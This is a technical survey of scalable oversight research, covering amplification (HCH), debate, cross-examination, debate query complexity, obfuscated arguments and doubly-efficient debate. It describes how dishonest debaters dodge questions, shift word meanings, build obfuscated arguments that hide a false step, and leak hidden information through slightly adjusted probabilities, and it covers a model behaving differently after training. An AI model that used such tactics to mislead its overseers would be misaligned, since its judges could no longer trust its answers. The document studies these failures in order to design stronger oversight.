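Hubinger was reasonably confident in his proofs but noted that he is not a complexity theorist. The result for strong HCH requires unlimited storage, so it does not describe any physical system.

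Readers disagreed about the value of these results. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so no real model could be the perfect one in the proofs, and safety arguments about the perfect model wouldn't cover real ones. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over, and said that one then needs guarantees for imperfect models. Another reader compared the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which assume unlimited data but still give more reason to trust an algorithm. But he found the HCH proofs less compelling than the one for debate, because he doesn't expect a real system to work by simulating a machine step by step.

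The proofs for amplification also have no equivalent of soundness, because HCH assumes that the model imitates the team exactly. The theorem does not cover a model that gives the team's answers during training and different ones afterwards. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore considers combining amplification with intermittent oversight, in which a person assisted by the model inspects the model as it changes.

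### How errors compound

Suppose a person splits a question in two, and copies of that person keep splitting the subquestions until there are three levels below the top. That makes 15 answers, including the top one. If each is independently right 99% of the time, and the final answer is right only when all 15 are, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. With ten levels there are 2,047 answers, and the chance falls to about one in a billion. To get back to 86%, each answer could be wrong only about once in 14,000 times. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula: if N steps each fail independently with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).

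A mild version of this appeared in the puzzle experiments. In permutation powering, the team was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers from X. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated.

Voting can greatly reduce errors. If five copies answer each yes-or-no question, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions, and the ten-level tree succeeds 98% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It divides a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead. The lead needed, k, grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

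This depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when every copy is the same model. If X misunderstands a question, most of its copies probably will too, and voting lowers accuracy on any question that X gets wrong more than half the time. Errors may also spread up the tree. A copy far down might ignore its question and send back an alarming message for the person at the top. Those on the levels above would have to decide whether to pass it on, and a persuasive message could reach the top even if it were false. A larger tree would produce more such messages.

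But the formula is too pessimistic if people notice mistakes in the answers they get. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) reports a case in which a language model got the right result from wrong sub-answers. The model was in effect solving the whole problem itself and using the sub-answers as hints, which won't work when the whole problem is too hard for it to solve alone. Christiano and colleagues built a check into their shortest-path puzzle. The program usually obtained two candidates for the first stop, tested whether each had a direct link from the start, and kept the closer one if both did.

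### Every branch or one path

In amplification, every answer in the tree feeds into the one above it, so a mistake anywhere can spoil the result. The judge in a ten-level debate only has to check ten splits and one final fact. But a debater chooses which ones, and a dishonest debater will steer towards questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge who is wrong about 1% of questions can wrongly decide far more than 1% of debates.

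Debate also needs less depth than amplification. Suppose a person wants to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations but can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names the best one, and Bob can win only by naming a better one, so two statements are enough. In amplification, the person splits the list in half, asks for the best destination in each half and compares the two answers. Each half is split in the same way, which takes ten levels. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage for debate whenever it is very hard to think of the right sub-questions. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, whereas amplification assumes that lying is harder than exposing the lie with questions a human could think of. This difference disappears if the developer also trains the model that asks the questions to look for inconsistencies in the answers.

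Amplification also has advantages over debate. It doesn't reward a model for persuading anyone, and the copy that answers a sub-question has no position on the main question to defend. It gives the model feedback at every step, while a debater only learns who won.

HCH of polynomial depth can solve any problem in PSPACE with each person doing polynomial work. As in the 2018 debate theorem, there is no limit on how much computation the honest AI needs, but HCH offers no guarantee against a dishonest model.

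### Recent work on recursive models

Amplification has had little testing since 2018. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the oversight methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Researchers have made more progress with models that split up tasks while people are using them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach language models to delegate sub-tasks to copies of themselves. Most of the sub-tasks in its experiments were smaller versions of the original task, as in the 2018 puzzles. Real projects also need other kinds of sub-tasks, such as searching for information or finding a bug in a program.

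*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) deals with a problem that also affects amplification: a model can create the wrong sub-tasks and then solve them all correctly. Its method also trains the model to write the criteria for grading sub-tasks. Because the same model does the work, rewarding the criteria by success on the task could raise the grades without improving the work. The criteria therefore need a separate training signal.

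Both systems learn from a reward that measures success on the task. They are evidence that models can learn to delegate, but amplification is meant for tasks that have no such reward, where the person's way of splitting the task has to take its place.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question how many tasks people can split in this way, and notes that sub-tasks can be too vague or lack necessary context. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that don't split easily. A specialist who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one from their own field, and the model learns from many such partial labels.

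## Cross-examination and how little the judge needs to read

Halving works only if Alice can describe each midpoint exactly, in a text short enough for the judge to read. *Writeup*, a 2020 Alignment Forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes attempts to debate within such a limit. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI ran debates over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

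Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team then made debaters support each claim with two to four sub-claims, in at most 250 characters, and spend the next round on one point in dispute. Dishonest debaters got around this by changing what their words meant depending on which sub-claim was attacked.

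### Questioning copies of a debater

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Either way, she never has to reveal that she counted 5 twice.

Here Bob can ask what "between" means. In the physics debates, settling what one phrase meant could take more text than the judge had time to read. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "its" refers to the ice alone, the displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it refers to the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase.

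Cross-examination is the team's remedy. Bob picks something Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters. The question goes to a copy of Alice as she was just after writing that text, so the copy doesn't know what Bob has attacked since. Such a copy is easy to make with a language model because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, one can query the same model with the later messages removed from its input. Bob may ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes.

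In the prime example, Bob asks a copy of Alice what "between 5 and 10" means. If the range leaves out 5, it contains only one prime, so her claim of two is false. If it includes 5, her ranges overlap and her total of five doesn't follow. If her copies give different answers, Bob shows the judge both.

People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. Two debaters could go back and replay the debate whenever one of them gave an answer the other hadn't expected, though this requires good faith. Or each debater could have a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question without knowing what happened in between, a version the team hadn't tested. They thought cross-examination helped in several examples, but this was an impression, not a measured gain in accuracy.

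### From PSPACE to NEXP

As with the word game, an algorithm with polynomial memory can explore every debate that the judge reads in full, so such debates can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Cross-examination avoids this limit because Alice's copies can answer questions about an object that nobody ever writes down.

Take the round table with a seat for every 100-digit number, and suppose that Alice claims a peaceful seating exists. Nobody could write out the plan, but Bob can ask copies of Alice who sits in a particular seat. If she has a real plan, every copy answers from it and Bob finds nothing wrong. If no peaceful seating exists, there are two possibilities:

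- **The copies mostly agree.** For every seat, they name one particular guest more than half the time. These usual answers add up to a complete plan, so somewhere in it a guest occupies two seats or two neighbours quarrel. Bob asks about those two seats and shows the judge the names.
- **The copies disagree somewhere.** For some seat, they name no guest more than half the time. Bob asks ten copies about that seat. The chance that all ten give the same name is at most (1/2)⁹, or one in 512, and otherwise he shows the judge two different names.

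Barnes and colleagues apply this argument to a machine whose snapshots are too large to write down. Bob halves the time span as before, but he chooses each half based on what copies of Alice would answer about single bits of the snapshots. Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Babai reported that a judge can also decide NEXP problems by questioning two provers who can't communicate, but that judge has to find a lie without an opponent's help.

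The argument relies on strong assumptions about both debaters. An honest Alice needs a plan for about 10¹⁰⁰ seats. Bob has to know what Alice's copies would say, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making both debaters the same model. Honest copies must also never contradict each other. If they slip 1% of the time, a dishonest Bob who asks one question ten times has about a 10% chance of catching a contradiction, and he has many questions to choose from. A commenter on the post raised a related worry, that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would naturally answer differently.

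Training could also be unstable, because Alice gains by being predictable to her own copies and unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy of her. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. The other team can predict and beat any move that teammates can agree on without speaking, so Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium.

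### Writing the computation down

If the computation is short enough to write out, the transcript itself can hold Alice to her story. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a protocol with three steps:

1. Alice writes out the transcript of the whole computation.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the parts of the transcript that this step depends on and checks that step alone.

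If Alice is honest, every step passes. If her final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. The computation may include questions to the human-judgement oracle, and each counts as one step, so the judge needs only a constant number of queries to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this as debate with cross-examination because their definition also lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to question a copy of a debater.

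*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge needs to read when the debate is about the value of a function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. Bits read from the input and from the debate transcript both count. The judge can choose where to look next after seeing each bit, and the debate can be any length.

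Suppose a circuit computes f. A circuit is a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

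For example, this circuit takes a majority vote of three bits. The input is 1, 0, 1, so the right answer is 1, but Alice claims 0.

| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first bit AND second bit | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | first bit OR second bit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 2 AND third bit | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's output follows from her values for gates 1 and 3, so the lie is in gate 3. Bob names gate 3, and the judge sees that 1 AND 1 can't be 0. Alice could have lied at a different gate, but at least one gate's value had to be inconsistent with its inputs, because otherwise every value would be correct, including the output.

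Naming one of s gates takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and the judge reads three more, so DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3. In the majority example the judge reads five bits, which is more than the three input bits. The protocol helps with larger circuits. The judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, and 43 bits for one with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also bound how much the judge must read when every route from a circuit's input to its output is short. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which of a gate's inputs to follow back, until they reach an input bit. The judge reads the route and that bit, which takes at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest route. For a circuit with 1,000,000 gates and a depth of 1,000, this is up to 1,001 bits, while naming a bad gate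 takes only 23.

### Checking the judge's own work

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a hint, a string of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for every such function. They start from the 2018 debate game, in which the judge reads the whole debate and runs a polynomial-time check on it. A circuit with m gates can do this check, where m is at most a fixed power of n. The debaters hold their debate as usual, then Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge now reads only log m + 3 bits, which is O(log n). Repeating the construction on the new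 judge doesn't reduce this number and can add three bits.

The proof in the other direction starts with a judge who reads a log n bits, for some fixed number a. Each bit has two possible values, so across all possible debates such a judge can look in fewer than nᵃ different places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never looks at. Later messages may depend on a skipped round, so the honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent and continues. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and the hint can be a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits.

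In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the number of bits the judge reads depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. For an input of n = one million bits and a circuit of n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits. That is still very few, but more than the roughly 20 queries they conclude are enough for an input of this size, however complex the problem.

A judge that doesn't toss coins must read at least 20 bits to decide any function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input. If the judge never looks at a particular input bit in any debate, changing that bit can't change who wins. So across all possible debates, the judge must be able to look at each of the n input bits, which requires reading at least log n bits. Tossing coins saves at most about three bits. To decide whether a million-bit input contains an odd number of 1s, a judge without coins needs to read between 20 and 23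 bits. Condon and colleagues' judge reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, but it can also read the whole input, which isn't counted.

If someone proved that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem in NP, the bound log s + 3 would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best lower bound anyone has proved for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n. So either the judge needs to read very few bits for every problem with efficient algorithms, or proving otherwise would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

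| Protocol | Judge's cost | Honest debater's cost | Dishonest debater's power | Problems covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-examination (Barnes and colleagues) | polynomial | no bound | unlimited, but copies can't communicate | NEXP |
| Naming one wrong step (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) | about l log T time for oracle questions of length l, and a constant number of oracle queries | about T log T | unlimited | any computation of T steps, including oracle queries |
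| Debate with few bits read (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) | O(log n) bits read | no bound | unlimited | PSPACE/poly |

### From bits to human time

The 2026 paper describes its result as a saving in human time, but people don't judge arguments one bit at a time. Suppose Bob disputes whether a study of caffeine has a clear flaw. The answer is one bit, but the judge may have to read several pages to give it, and some people will take much longer than others. The theorem leaves open how much human time one such judgement takes.

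Also, unlike a gate, a sentence taken out of an argument may mean different things to different readers. Barnes and colleagues expected judges to look back at earlier rounds to understand the last one. The amount of this reading grows with the depth of the debate, and DQC cannot account for it.

The judge must also know the rules of the computation. To check gate 517,302, the judge must know whether it is an AND or an OR and which gates feed into it, and DQC does not count this knowledge. If the computation is a computer program, a machine can look up these details. The main theorem also requires Alice to write out the judge's own computation, but nobody has the circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden, and human judgement as an oracle, among their open problems. The 2023 protocol avoids this difficulty by treating a person's whole answer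 as a single step, but Alice must still be able to write out every other step.

The transcript doesn't count towards DQC either. Alice writes a million values so that the judge can read 23 bits, and a trillion so that the judge can read 43. Leaving the transcript out makes sense if human time is much more expensive than computing time, but the developer still has to pay to generate it in every training debate.

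Even when the verdict is correct, Alice has some control over what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a form of cross-examination for computations that involve chance. Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. She can adjust these numbers slightly to convey information about something nobody asked about, without hurting her chance of winning. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which requires more work from the judge. They measure the information in everything the judge is able to see, but a judge who reads only 23 bits can't learn more than 23 bits about anything, so reading little gives some protection.

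Finally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a known circuit, the debaters need less, since each only has to run it. For other problems in PSPACE, they must also play the original debate perfectly, and nobody knows whether O(log n) bits are still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

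## Obfuscated arguments

Limited computing power also causes trouble in debates between people. In one of the 2019 physics debates, about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far, Barnes played both sides. She believed that, ignoring friction, they must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the pressures in the two pipes differ, so one squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

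Although a judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to settle debates by judging one small claim, without weighing two large arguments about physics they don't understand.

### The debates of 2020

In *Debate update*, a December 2020 Alignment Forum post, Barnes and Christiano describe further tests of debate on physics puzzles. The debaters were colleagues and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

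The team also changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a new trick:

- **Misleading true claims.** A debater could support a wrong answer with claims that were each true. Each round now included an extra question, about which answer was better given everything said in that round, and the honest debater could choose to dispute that.
- **Overconfidence.** Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure looks better 98% of the time. The new scoring rule cost the liar much more in the other 2% of cases than it gained in the 98%.
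- **Stalling.** A debater could keep steering the debate back to the same point. Debaters now had to pay a small part of their score to choose which claim to dispute next.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained the effect of making debaters give up points to keep looking for a mistake. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can reach it after giving up points a few times, then win them back. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake.

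This rule assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often make arguments where the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Under the payment rule, the honest debater would then keep paying and lose, even though the rule was meant to make the dishonest debater lose.

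Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. An argument is obfuscated if:

1. its conclusion is false, and both debaters know this;
2. a small number of wrong steps make it invalid;
3. neither debater can feasibly find a wrong step, and the argument is too large for random checks to be likely to find one.

### Hiding a factor

The standard example uses prime numbers. A computer can show that a number is composite, meaning not prime, without finding any of its factors. If p is a prime larger than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation never uses 3 or 5. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and RSA encryption depends on this.

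*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an obfuscated argument. A 600-digit number x is the product of two different secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Alice, a debater, claims that x is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range from 2 to √x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. She chooses the intervals so that the smaller prime is about equally likely to be in any of them.

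Nine of Alice's ten claims are true. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which shows that x is composite, so both know that one claim is false, but neither knows which one. When Bob disputes her claim about an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. If Bob could reliably choose the interval that contains a factor, he would find the factor after a few hundred rounds, so a reliable way of refuting Alice would also be a way of factoring x.

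Bob can only guess, and his first guess is right one time in ten. If it is wrong, the interval he chose has no factor, so everything Alice says afterwards is true. The chance that his interval still contains a factor after three levels is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. The same debate would have to run about 700 times to give an even chance of catching Alice once. In a debate that continues down to a single number, Bob's chance is about one in 10³⁰⁰. If he misses, the judge divides x by that number, correctly finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

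Barnes and colleagues had already described something similar for counting. Suppose both debaters know how many primes are in a large range, but can only estimate how many are in each part of it. Alice claims eight too many. She estimates the count for each half and adds half the excess to each, so neither half looks more suspicious. If Bob picks halves at random, the expected excess halves each round. After 20 rounds, the chance that Alice is still defending a false claim is at most about one in 131,000. Halving worked for the primes up to 16 because Bob knew the true count for every half.

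### A recipe for other questions

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone can tell, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which. Alice can then support each claim with another pair built the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

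For a physics question, Alice chooses a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then does the same for each of those points. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to easily defend a false claim.

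As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including the melting iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easier way to find the flaw than to check every step.

The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could probably get good at making them with practice. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation emerged in these experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters will tend towards it in some settings. That seems reasonable, but the experiments don't show how often it would happen.

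### Why the PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out

In the theorem of Irving and colleagues, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would factor x. Irving and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that optimal play might be computationally infeasible. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often make it infeasible on purpose, in ordinary language, and in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest debating.

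Real debaters would have limited computing power, but researchers hoped that a model with clever shortcuts could unpack just the relevant parts of its reasoning, even if writing out the whole argument in human terms would take exponentially many steps. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). MA is NP with a judge who can toss coins. Merlin writes one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

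*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calculates how much work this requires. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step is a shortcut that would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full justification has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 steps behind it, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, he has to examine the justifications for all of them, which takes a million steps.

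Using the same model for both debaters doesn't help, because neither copy knows where the flaw is. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because copies of Alice can all answer that an interval contains no factor.

Amplification has the same weakness, even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose the person at the top of the tree wants to know whether x is prime and asks ten copies of the model to search one interval each for a factor. Each copy searches as well as it can, finds nothing and answers that there is no factor. Nine are right but the tenth has missed one, so the person wrongly concludes that x is prime. Barnes described the general case in a comment on the 2020 post, where the person splits a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. This can look just like a good decomposition that leads to a right answer, unless someone unpacks the entire tree.

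### Why the judge can't just reject these arguments

The judge could rule against Alice whenever Bob says there is a flaw that he can't find. That would defeat obfuscated arguments, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument for a true conclusion.

| | Alice's conclusion is true | Alice's conclusion is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice says | Every step is very likely right | Every step is very likely right |
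| Bob says | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| The judge checks one step | It is right | It is almost always right |

Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics to compare with the obfuscated ones. Each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written. The honest debater was almost 100% confident in the individual steps, and the dishonest debater never claimed a probability below 96%. A judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable to expect. But if each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are right.

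An obfuscated argument also doesn't reflect why the debater believes its conclusion, but the same may be true of an honest expert's argument. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts developed over many examples, and they have to replace these with a longer argument that a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to that standard in steps a layperson can check.

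The primality example is easier than most, and Barnes and Christiano don't think it would cause trouble in a real debate. An honest debater can show that x is composite by giving a proof that the fast test works. The proof is fairly short, so the honest debater might convince the judge that an opponent would have found any mistake in it, whereas the opponent could easily fail to find a factor. In other subjects it is harder to know whether an opponent's failure to find a flaw is evidence that there isn't one. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

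### Proposed remedies

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one way of breaking down a problem will get messy and another will be clean, having tried both before. The physicist could only prove this by going through all those problems again.

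Barnes and Christiano hoped to deal with such knowledge through "imitative generalization", also called "learning the prior". Barnes illustrated it for Filan with photographs of dogs. Suppose that every husky in the labelled photographs is standing in snow. A neural network might learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalization instead searches for a written guide to dog breeds:

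1. People who don't know the breeds use a candidate guide to label the photographs, and the guide scores well if their labels are correct.
2. People also say how plausible the guide seemed before they saw any photographs. "Snow means husky" does badly here.
3. The search keeps the guide with the best combined score.
4. People use this guide to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels.

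In a physics debate, the guide could record which methods tend to work, so debaters wouldn't have to argue about every past example. But a useful guide would probably be far too long for a person to read without help from debate or amplification. It would also have to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network while remaining understandable to people. Barnes, who was no longer working on debate, said in 2021 that they had no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

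*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests a way to test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to answer. In the factoring example, Bob picks two large primes and gives their product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen x. If she claims that an interval has no factor when Bob knows it has one, he can show the judge the factor. The test requires Bob to make problems that look like the original and whose answers he knows, which isn't always possible. With cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that finding any input with a given output is infeasible, Bob couldn't make even one solved example. The essay leaves open which problems the method covers.

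Barnes and Christiano also considered restricting debate to arguments in which random checks would find a flaw. Such an argument must be either short or so robust that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. If at least 300 of 1,000 steps would have to be wrong, ten random checks would find a wrong one about 97% of the time. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments. The prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires a form of robustness.

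Another reader of the 2020 post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge can understand. Alice couldn't do this for her claim about x, because she would have to write down about 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Barnes agreed that the proposal works and said it was close to how she imagined debates would work in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, so it reaches only MA, not PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction.

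## Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate guarantees that an honest debater with realistic computing power beats a liar with unlimited computing power, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They meant it to fix four problems with the 2018 model of debate: people's judgements vary; those judgements are expensive, so their exact number matters; real debaters have limited computing power; and lying should be harder than refuting a lie, even for a liar who is far more capable than the opponent.

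### The definition

A debate protocol consists of instructions for an honest Alice, who argues that the answer to a question is yes, instructions for an honest Bob, who argues that it is no, and rules for the judge. Three quantities describe its cost:

- P, the honest debaters' running time
- V, the judge's running time
- q, the number of queries the judge makes to the human-judgement oracle

A query here is one whole question to a person, whereas in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues it is a single bit that the judge reads.

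The protocol must also meet two conditions, for some probability c above 1/2 and some probability s below 1/2:

- **Completeness.** If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** If the right answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

The honest debater must do this within time P, while the opponent has unlimited computing time. A protocol is doubly efficient if P is polynomial in the length of the question, V grows at most in proportion to the lengths of the question and of one query, and q grows more slowly than the question's length and ideally stays constant.

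The 2018 definition put no limit on P's computation, so a protocol could satisfy it even if defending the truth took more computation than any real model could perform.

Under the new definition, the honest debater has a better than even chance of winning against every opponent. This does not imply that honesty is the best strategy against any particular opponent, or that training will find the honest strategy.

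Brown-Cohen and colleagues also keep the debate running after training, whereas in the 2018 design the trained model could answer directly. Alice and Bob debate each question without human involvement, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. This saves human time but requires running two models on every question.

### When people always give the same answer

The first theorem, 5.1, works out how much computation and reading the halving argument from the PSPACE proof requires. Suppose a program runs for T steps, uses S symbols of memory and sometimes asks a person a question. Alice runs it once, keeps a record and supplies the midpoint snapshots from that record. Bob reruns the parts in dispute in a number of steps proportional to T. The judge reads about log T snapshots and checks one step, which may require asking a person one question. For a million steps and snapshots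 of 1,000 symbols, the judge reads about 20,000 symbols.

This works badly when the program needs a lot of memory. A program that reviews a long contract might keep the whole text in memory, so the judge would have to read something as long as the contract 20 times. Theorem 5.3 avoids this with the pointing protocol, in which Alice writes the transcript and Bob names one wrong step. The judge's time is about l log T, where l is the length of the question put to a person. The result covers every polynomial-time computation.

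In both theorems, the honest debater runs in time about T log T, only slightly more than the time needed to solve the problem without a debate. The extra log T factor comes from keeping track of the position in the computation.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because each step has one right answer and Bob can work it out, predicting what a person would say wherever the program requires human judgment.

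### When people disagree

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by sending each query to a newly picked random person, so the program's final answer is random too. The program counts as solving a problem if it gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time.

Chance was a problem for the 2018 game, since Alice could claim that a fair coin came up heads 1,000 times in a row, and Bob could dispute only one toss. The new protocol doesn't let Alice choose how any toss comes out. She claims that the program says yes with probability at least 2/3, and the debaters go through the program one step at a time:

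1. Alice states the probability that this step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps it depends on. For a mechanical step, this is 0 or 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters do this, so neither number can depend on the other.
3. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step comes out as yes, and otherwise as no.
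4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate to challenge Alice's probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many randomly chosen people that one question. Bob wins if the share who say yes is too far from Alice's probability, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides who wins.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75, then picks 0.62 while Bob picks 0.81. The numbers add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the step comes out as yes. If Bob had seen Alice's 0.62 first, he could have forced a no by choosing 0.2. Without seeing it, he can't control the result, because adding a random number to any number he picks and dropping the whole number gives a result that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Alice can't control it either if Bob's number is random. So she can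 cheat only by misstating a probability, and Bob can check each one by predicting people's answers himself.

### Why the result must be robust

Alice can still cheat slightly at every step. If the true probability is 75% and she says 75.1%, only an enormous poll would catch her. Whether many small lies add up to a false conclusion depends on the program.

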